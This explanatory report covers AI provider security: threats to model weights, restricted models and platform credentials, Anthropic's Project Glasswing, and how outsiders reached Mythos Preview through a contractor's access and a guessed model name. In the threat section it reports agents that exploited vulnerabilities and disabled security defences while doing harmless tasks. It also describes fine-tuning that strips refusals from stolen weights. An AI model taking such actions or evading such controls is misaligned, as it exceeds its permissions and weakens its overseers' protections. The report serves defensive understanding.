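# The security of AI providers: model weights, unreleased models and platform access as targets

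## What an AI provider has to protect, and from whom

An AI provider is a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and serves them to others. Most customers never hold a copy of the model they use. Their programs send requests and receive answers through an interface called an API, while the model runs on computers that the provider owns or rents. The provider can charge for use, watch for abuse and cut off a customer only while the use passes through its own service.

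Provider security means keeping that control by protecting the provider's models, secrets, accounts, staff and suppliers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), is the usual starting point. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. Much of its advice is ordinary computer security, but the assets are less ordinary, and they differ a good deal in where they are kept and in what a provider can still do after losing them.

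### Weights, access and secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider. RAND focused on weights because they are the product of all the data, methods and computing power that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of this and needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model. The thief might infer the architecture from the stolen file, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These prices are from 2024, but the file is worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one.

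Weights are also kept in many places. RAND lists five: the cluster that trains the model, the research environment where staff adjust and test it, internal deployment for the company's own use, the servers behind the public API, and "on-premises" installations, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Training also produces checkpoints, copies saved along the way that can represent months of computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds cloud companies, because when a provider sells its models through a cloud partner, sensitive information passes between the two organisations. The paper also notes that a computer normally has to decrypt weights to use them, so encrypting the stored file does not protect them while they are in use.

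The size of frontier weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, so copying them is slower and easier to notice than copying a document. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the weights themselves, so a provider can limit their access to a narrow interface.

Once a copy of a model's weights is out, nobody can recall it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report's point that there is no way to roll back all the existing copies after a public download. The provider is no better off if a thief keeps the file private, and may not even know where the copy is.

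The thief can also remove the safeguards. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples, can undo this. Most of the research concerns open-weight models, which anyone may download, but it also applies to stolen models because the thief has the weights too. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but fewer than 100 training examples can reverse these techniques, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The update considered it more promising to filter harmful topics out of the training data, the method that O'Brien and colleagues advocate. The case for filtering now looks weaker. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a change in parameterisation (how a model's numbers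 encode what it computes) can easily reproduce the apparent resistance, so safety measures at this stage of training may add little or no resistance of their own. The dispute hardly matters for a model meant for cyber defence, because its maker can't very well filter out the knowledge of how attacks work.

Losing control of platform access is less serious than losing the weights. Platform access is the ability to use a model through the provider's service without holding its weights. A credential protects it, such as a password, key or token that proves a user or program may enter. Someone with a stolen credential can use the model, but its safeguards and the provider's monitoring stay in place. Prompts may produce unsafe behaviour for a while, but as Gekker and colleagues note, they don't give the attacker an unconstrained copy. When the provider notices, it can cancel the credential.

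Cancelling a stolen credential doesn't bring back what the intruder has already taken. Whoever received the model's answers still has them, and enough answers can be used to train another model, a practice known as distillation. Credentials also end up on staff laptops, in customers' code and in contractors' environments, where the provider's own security team may see very little. An employee's login can also lead to source code and internal documents, and an intruder who keeps widening that account's permissions may get within reach of the weights.

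Unreleased models, which are available only within a provider or to chosen testers, have weights and access points like any other model. Under restricted release, a provider lets only approved organisations use a model because it judges wider access dangerous, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. If an outsider uses such a model, that is a loss even if the weights are not stolen, because the restriction has failed.

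Research secrets are the unpublished methods, code and designs that let a provider train better or cheaper models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND work on weights, treats them as harder to protect than weights because they have no single location. A training recipe may exist as code on a developer's hard drive, in internal documentation, in a slide shown to executives and in the memories of a dozen people. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the smallest, so the provider has no terabyte-sized file to monitor. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism (the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models) could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

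Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, ready to run, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made all their later models far more usable. Methods of this general kind matter a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

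The value depends on the recipient, however. A recipe is of limited use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to follow it, though they can sell it to someone who has them. A secret also loses value over time, since other researchers may find the same thing on their own within weeks or years. A court can order a rival to hand back documents, but the people who read them will still remember the idea.

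### The attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the effort they can put into one operation. The first is a single person with limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000, which covers many hobbyists. The second is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, which includes criminal syndicates and industrial spies. Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups make up the top two categories. An ordinary state operation is comparable to 100 specialists working for a year on $10 million, and the leading countries can run more than 100 of these a year. The rare top-priority operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for years on up to $1 billion. RAND's five security levels correspond to these categories, and a system's level depends on the strongest attacker it could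 probably withstand.

Insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it, are hard to place on a scale that ranks attackers by money and manpower. RAND puts them in the middle category, reasoning that a disgruntled senior researcher has a small budget but already has the access that others must spend months trying to get. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on many points, especially what states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Insiders also include former employees and people whom a rival or a foreign intelligence service has placed in the company.

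Competitors can hire industrial spies, recruit a provider's staff, or open accounts on its service and train their own model on the answers. States want much the same things and have more ways of getting them. Gekker and colleagues cite the US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment, which named AI as a priority target for foreign intelligence services. It is hard to know how often such operations succeed. RAND warns that advanced intruders mostly go undiscovered for years, so a count of known cases will be too low.

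A provider's own models may also be a threat. RAND's 2024 ladder covers only human operations, but providers now run AI agents inside their own networks. These are models that carry out long tasks with their own tools and permissions. Gekker and colleagues argue that agents combine the difficult features of insiders and outsiders, because they have broad access, as employees do, and can act at a scale that overwhelms security methods designed for watching a few trusted people. An outside attacker might take control of an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents may also breach security without an attacker. In research that Gekker and colleagues cite, agents working on harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defences that stood in their way. An agent can't plug in a USB stick or follow someone through a locked door without human help.

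### Fixing a browser and guarding a password

An AI provider can help make other companies' software safer while its own systems remain exposed. For example, its model might find a serious flaw in a web browser, and the browser's maker might fix it, making millions of people safer. An attacker could still get into one of the provider's internal systems using an old password that a contractor had reused.

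The password belongs to provider security, while the browser belongs to AI for cyber defence, which means using AI models to find and fix flaws in software or to investigate attacks, whoever owns the systems. People confuse the two partly because the phrase "AI security" covers both. Gekker and colleagues define the phrase broadly enough to include protecting model weights and using AI to strengthen defensive tools, and they list it among the terms that need clearer definition. Preliminary draft guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), distinguish securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI, and show these as three overlapping circles.

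| | AI for cyber defence (the browser) | Provider security (the password) |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Other people's software, and everyone who relies on it | The provider's weights, unreleased models, secrets and accounts |
| Who is responsible | The software's maker, who has to ship a fix, and the users who have to install it | The provider, with its cloud partners and contractors |
| Skills needed | Finding flaws, showing that an attacker could exploit them, writing patches | Managing logins and permissions, vetting staff, checking suppliers, reading logs, guarding buildings |
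| Measure of success | Flaws found and fixed, attacks explained | Intruders kept out, or noticed and removed before they take anything |

The last row probably misleads people the most. A provider can count and publish the flaws its model has found. Good security at the provider itself mostly results in no visible incidents, but a company that has failed to notice an intruder sees no incidents either.

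RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights gives a rough idea of how much finding software flaws would help a provider protect them. On a generous count, about ten depend on a flaw in code that a bug-finding model might catch. Twelve involve either targeting people (through bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate) or gaining physical access to equipment. Another four concern credentials, and the rest include badly configured systems, forgotten copies of sensitive data and vendors with too much access.

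The expert ratings collected by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more telling than a list of routes, which doesn't show which ones attackers use. Their experts judged several routes feasible even for the hobbyist with $1,000, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees and social engineering (tricking someone into giving access). These routes work mainly because of the defender's human and process failures. However, the ratings are judgements by about 20 people and concern research secrets. The method also comes from the 2024 study, which assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic defences, and a frontier provider ought to be better defended.

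The two activities overlap. The provider's staff use browsers too. More importantly, a provider can use its models to look for vulnerabilities in its own code. Gekker and colleagues think this could matter a good deal, because software vulnerabilities currently enable many attacks on AI infrastructure. They also expect AI coding agents to make formal verification cheaper. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property, such as that a machine can't send more than a fixed amount of data out of the network. These are research proposals, and several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security services to AI providers, but the reasoning seems sound.

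A model could even help with the password. Given access logs, it might detect unusual activity on the contractor's account at three in the morning. But someone would first have to collect the logs from the contractor's systems, give the model permission to read them, and make sure a person acted on the alert. Those tasks are themselves part of provider security, and the monitoring model becomes another system inside the network with broad access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants may show staff information they are not authorised to see.

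It is plausible that providers with strong cyber capabilities remain exposed through platform security and access control, which cover who holds a credential, what it gives access to, and how soon anyone notices its misuse. Expert opinion leans toward this view, but real incidents are better evidence and could contradict it. The view would look weak if attackers had mostly got in through obscure software flaws of the kind a strong model finds, or if providers' models had been catching intruders who logged in with valid passwords.

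## Project Glasswing: a restricted model used to defend other organisations' software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to attack them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a programme for using it defensively. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation, would use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

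Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. It had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and it expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, so it wanted defenders to use the model first. It was most worried about the model's ability to build exploits, which are working ways of using a vulnerability, or flaw, to attack software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. This ability was a primary reason for the restricted release.

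### From source code to patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's fairly simple method for having the model search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel. To keep the copies from all finding the same bug, they gave each one a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting. A file that reads raw data from the internet ranks high, for example, and one that only defines constants ranks low.

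Each copy reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to check. One flaw found this way was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture, with the number 65,535 meaning "no slice". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so the number never causes trouble. But an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 slices, and one of them would have the same number as the empty entries. FFmpeg would treat a nonexistent block as real, write outside the proper area of memory, and crash. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. The researchers doubted that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack.

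If a guess holds up, the model writes a bug report with a proof of concept, meaning an input that triggers the flaw. A machine can check this proof. For memory errors like the one in FFmpeg, a standard tool detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, so an invented bug fails the test. Another copy of the model then reads the report and discards trivial bugs. Human experts validate the serious ones before anyone contacts the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reports they reviewed. The maintainer then has to write a fix, and users have to install it.

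The early steps are cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The later steps depend on people, and they are much slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave these figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, as of 22 May:

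| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw still lay ahead, and that it had probably overlooked some patches. But it also acknowledged that there was a bottleneck, as several maintainers were badly overstretched and some had asked it to slow down.

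In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice, because publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic had also published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of some findings so that it could later prove it had them. Still, outsiders could not check most of the findings at the time.

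The Firefox results are easier to check because the browser's maker, Mozilla, fixed the bugs itself and published a sample of the reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the model with 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

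Mozilla rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause and doesn't usually build exploits to test them, so these figures don't show that 180 bugs could each be used to break into Firefox. Firefox also runs web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off process, so a real attacker would generally have to chain several flaws together. The logs contained many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier design change.

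Mozilla attributes the increase both to better models and to better ways of using them. It had started with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had spent months building a system that assigned files to the model, removed duplicates and passed results to engineers.

### How large the jump was

The evidence for a jump is much stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times.

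The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

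Both simulated networks were easy targets in some respects. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

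Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply, partly because of Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

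Curl is only one project, and its code had already been searched heavily for flaws. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, while Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That could matter a good deal, since people spend so much time checking reports.

### Fable 5 and OpenAI's counterpart

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

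Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful cyber work. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so a user who finds a minor way around them will usually reach only harmless material.

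So the public could now use the model, and the restriction applied only to the version with fewer safeguards. This makes provider security more important, because the classifiers are separate from the model. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would have the model that underlies Mythos 5, without the classifiers.

OpenAI built a similar system, and began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). By August its programme, Daybreak, had two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95%, while the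 general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2% under Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could chain the two flaws, and Google issued a fix. Google is also a Glasswing partner and offers Mythos Preview to other participants through its cloud.

### The access list as a target

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If a provider's safety case is that a model is too dangerous for the public but safe with approved defenders, it depends on which defenders are approved and on the security of every login they hold. An attacker may need only a working account at the least careful approved organisation or at a contractor. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through an account at a contractor in April 2026.

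Glasswing grew from about 50 partners in April to about 200 organisations in June, and each may have many employees who use the model. In October Anthropic moved to a three-tier system in which security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires applicants to prove who they are, describe their work and attest to their security controls. By default, Anthropic retains data on how they use the models to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access.

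Much of this is ordinary credential management. Customers on the Defense tier, the only one open to individuals, have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys. Until then their keys expire every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but the thief keeps any exploits already obtained with it. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September.

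A provider also can't enforce rules that depend on information it lacks about its users. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

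### Is restricted release worth it?

The main argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders time to fix the worst flaws before attackers find them. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Carlini and colleagues compare these models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers to some extent, as people had feared, but they are now a basic part of defence. The researchers expect AI models to favour defenders eventually, after a transition that may be "tumultuous".

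The value of the head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix, and the early figures were poor. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 findings disclosed to 281 open-source projects by 22 May, of which 97 were confirmed as patched. Patches can also help attackers for a while, since Mythos Preview could build exploits for flaws that were public but that many users had not yet fixed. But Mozilla's experience suggests that an organisation with enough engineers and control over its own code can fix flaws very quickly. The head start probably helps such organisations most and volunteer maintainers least.

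Sceptics also question whether Mythos had many new capabilities to restrict. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* argues that the case for restriction fails if older models can do largely the same things. Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He may be right, or nearly right, but Anthropic was mainly concerned about exploits, which his claim doesn't address.

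Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside testing found GPT-5.5-Cyber as good as Mythos at both finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI thinks many comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were misleading, because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Even so, a lead of several months over the trend is short, and a restriction by one company loses much of its value when a competitor releases a similar model.

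Anthropic believes that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users, attackers will almost certainly gain access to some accounts. Restricting access still seems better than not restricting it where casual criminals are concerned, because it slows them down and makes them use accounts that the provider monitors. But a state could acquire an account, use it sparingly and keep whatever it obtained.

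Many people also dislike the idea of private companies deciding who gets protected. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they have access to the model, which partly answers the objection. Anthropic chose partners partly on this basis, and estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. It also scanned open-source software itself. In August it created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). None of this helps a hospital or water company with flaws in software it wrote for itself.

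Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. So far the US government has taken on a larger role instead, and it helps review every new organisation that applies for the highest of the three tiers. This leaves the decision less in the hands of a private company, but organisations in other countries may not find it much fairer.

### What providers do with their own systems

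Anthropic and OpenAI have published very little about using these models to protect their own systems. Anthropic listed itself among the launch partners that would use Mythos Preview in their defensive work. In May it said that much of its own infrastructure depends on the open-source projects it had scanned, and it promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. In their announcements, neither company says how many flaws have been found in its own code, how long they took to fix, or whether a model has caught an intruder.

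Some other companies have disclosed more. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Amazon reported that Mythos Preview helped it strengthen code in some of its best-tested environments. That may also protect Anthropic, which serves its models partly through Amazon's cloud. A provider has good reason not to describe weaknesses it hasn't fixed, but Mozilla published details after releasing its fixes.

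There are also signs that models can help after an attacker has got into an account. Mythos Preview helped one bank in Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used AI to investigate a break-in in July. For most network defenders, though, Anthropic gave more traditional advice in May, which was to install patches faster, tighten default settings, require more than a password to log in and keep comprehensive logs.

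## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, April 2026

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

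The group seems to have used the model for nothing more harmful than building websites. But Anthropic had restricted it to approved defenders because it was good at building exploits, and the restriction failed on the first day.

### From LiteLLM to Mythos Preview

The incident began outside Anthropic, when a hacking group known as TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program send requests to many AI models in one format. A second group, Lapsus$, then used the compromise to get into Mercor, a startup that recruits people to produce training data and feedback for AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Lapsus$ deliberately targeted Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. The data included the personal information of job candidates, some of whom are now suing. Mercor also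 handled data belonging to model developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

Tom's Hardware traces the chain one step further back, to a company called Delve, whose fake security credentials allegedly led to the LiteLLM breach. This claim is doubtful because Delve helps companies obtain security certifications, and a worthless certificate couldn't have let an attacker in, though it might explain why nobody noticed weak defences.

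The Mercor breach revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of its models, according to Bloomberg's source, whom Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes. A provider has to give each model an address or name so that programs can request it, and a regular pattern is convenient. Someone who knows the addresses of several older models can often work out the next model's address.

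Bloomberg's source also had permission to use Anthropic models and the software for testing them, through contract work evaluating the company's models. The group combined this access with internet search tools that security researchers commonly use. It also ran bots that searched GitHub, where developers share code, and other unsecured sites for details that Anthropic and other companies had posted.

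On launch day the group made "an educated guess" about where Mythos Preview was, and guessed correctly. Accounts differ on what it guessed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a web address, while Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, says the users reportedly just changed a model name. Both accounts may describe the same action, since a request to a model service usually has to specify a model, and a user can request a different one by editing a few characters.

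That edit should have no effect. Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what that user may do. The contractor's credential was genuine, so authentication worked. If the published accounts are right, the server then either failed to check whether this user was allowed to use this model, or checked against a permission that was far too broad. One Slashdot reader guessed that Anthropic had put Mythos Preview behind a general permission for testers of unreleased models. This is speculation, but it would fit another claim by Bloomberg's source, that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models".

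The group kept using Mythos Preview regularly. Its members were curious about new models and didn't want to cause havoc, the source said, and they avoided cybersecurity prompts partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* describes the environment as a development system for outside vendors, separate from the systems that serve paying customers. Anthropic's statement did not address the claims by Bloomberg's source about the guessed web address, the launch-day timing or the other unreleased models.

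Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. It is unclear how the rest of the group gained access through one person. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, writes that the contractor exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. Miller gives no source for this, and the passages of Bloomberg's report that Slashdot reproduced mention only the person's own permission. The difference matters because when several people share a key, the provider can't tell from its logs which of them sent a request.

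The accounts also disagree on who discovered the intrusion. Agnidipta Sarkar, of the security company ColorTokens, credited Anthropic with detecting and containing the breach. But Anthropic said it was investigating a report, and Hart writes in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that a reporter uncovered it. Hart's version is more convincing because the group still had access, and could demonstrate it, when Bloomberg's source spoke to the reporter.

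Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the claim that nobody in the group used the model for hacking still depends on the word of someone involved. Anthropic could presumably settle the question from its prompt logs.

### Controls that could have broken the chain

Ordinary security measures exist for every step.

| Step | Ordinary control | Who could have applied it |
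|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM compromise gives Lapsus$ a way into Mercor | Check new versions of open-source tools before installing them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach | Mercor |
| Lapsus$ takes about four terabytes | Store each client's data separately, limit what one login can read, and raise an alarm on large transfers | Mercor |
| The data reveals how Anthropic names its models | Give unreleased models random names, and change the pattern after a leak | Anthropic |
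| Other members of the group use the contractor's access | Tie each login to a physical key or an approved device | Anthropic and the contractor |
| The access opens Mythos Preview | Keep a list of permitted users for each model and refuse everyone else | Anthropic |
| The use continues for two weeks | Compare the logs with the list of permitted users | Anthropic |

The measures at Mercor would have protected the job candidates but might not have protected Mythos Preview. A person with permission to test Anthropic's earlier models would presumably have seen how Anthropic named them, and the group was also collecting such details from public websites. Tom's Hardware probably goes too far in saying that the breach at Mercor caused the one at Anthropic. The leaked data made the guess easier, but a correct guess should not have been enough to gain access.

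Random names would have been only a modest improvement, because about 50 organisations had to know where to send their requests. An address that so many people use soon turns up in code, logs and support messages, so a provider should assume that attackers know it.

A list of permitted users for each model, a standard feature of cloud services, would probably have helped the most, because the server would have refused the request no matter how the group had learned the address. But if Anthropic had asked this contractor to evaluate Mythos Preview, the contractor might have been on the list. Anthropic would then have needed narrower permissions, for named people working on a particular evaluation for a limited time.

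Physical security keys would have made the access harder to share, though a determined employee could still let a friend use their computer or relay prompts and answers. Anthropic's newer login rules for its cyber customers are a step in this direction, but the weakness in April was at a supplier.

Monitoring should have detected the unauthorised use even if the other controls had failed. Building simple websites could hide the group from a monitor that searches prompts for signs of hacking, but not as easily from a check on who was using the model. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher whom Hart interviewed, pointed out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. Only a limited set of organisations was supposed to be using Mythos Preview in the first two weeks, so Anthropic could have checked the active accounts by hand. An account that used a restricted cyber model to make simple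 websites should also have looked strange.

Several people in the security industry recommended more elaborate measures in Alger (2026), *Security Leaders Discuss the Claude Mythos Breach*. Most of them work for companies that sell security products. Sarkar advocated microsegmentation, dividing a network into many small parts so that an intruder in one cannot move to the next. This could keep an intruder away from Anthropic's other systems, but it would not have protected a model that was already reachable from the vendor's part of the network. Ram Varadarajan, whose company Acalvio makes decoys, suggested planting them inside the network to expose intruders. That might have suited this case quite well. A provider could invent plausible names for models that don't exist and investigate anyone who requests one, though this would miss a group that guesses a real model's name on its first attempt.

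None of these controls requires finding hidden software flaws, which Mythos Preview is good at. The model might have helped read the logs, but a short script comparing two lists would have done nearly as well.

### Two accidental exposures in March

AFP counted the Mythos incident as Anthropic's third security problem within a month. In the first two, Anthropic itself accidentally made files public.

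*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that close to 3,000 unpublished files in the system Anthropic uses to publish its website were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system made each uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and Anthropic had apparently forgotten to do this for some of them. Many were discarded images and logos, but the files also included a draft announcement of Mythos, which described it as the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and details of an invitation-only retreat for the heads of large European companies. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave.

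Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (content management system, software for running a website). It said that the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture, and that its AI tools had not caused the mistake.

The iter.ca blog post *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* explains the technical cause. Anthropic's website uses Sanity, a commercial publishing service that by default lets anyone read published content without logging in. Some websites need this because the visitor's browser fetches the content directly. Anthropic's website did not, so Anthropic could have switched the feature off without losing anything. The blogger found this public access by asking Claude to try some requests.

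Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by deleting the draft, but Sanity keeps old revisions (for a year by default on large companies' accounts), so the blogger could still read it by requesting an earlier version. The blogger emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m., got a reply nine minutes later, and found the problem fixed the next morning. The draft dated from 13 March, so it may have been readable for almost two weeks before anyone reported it.

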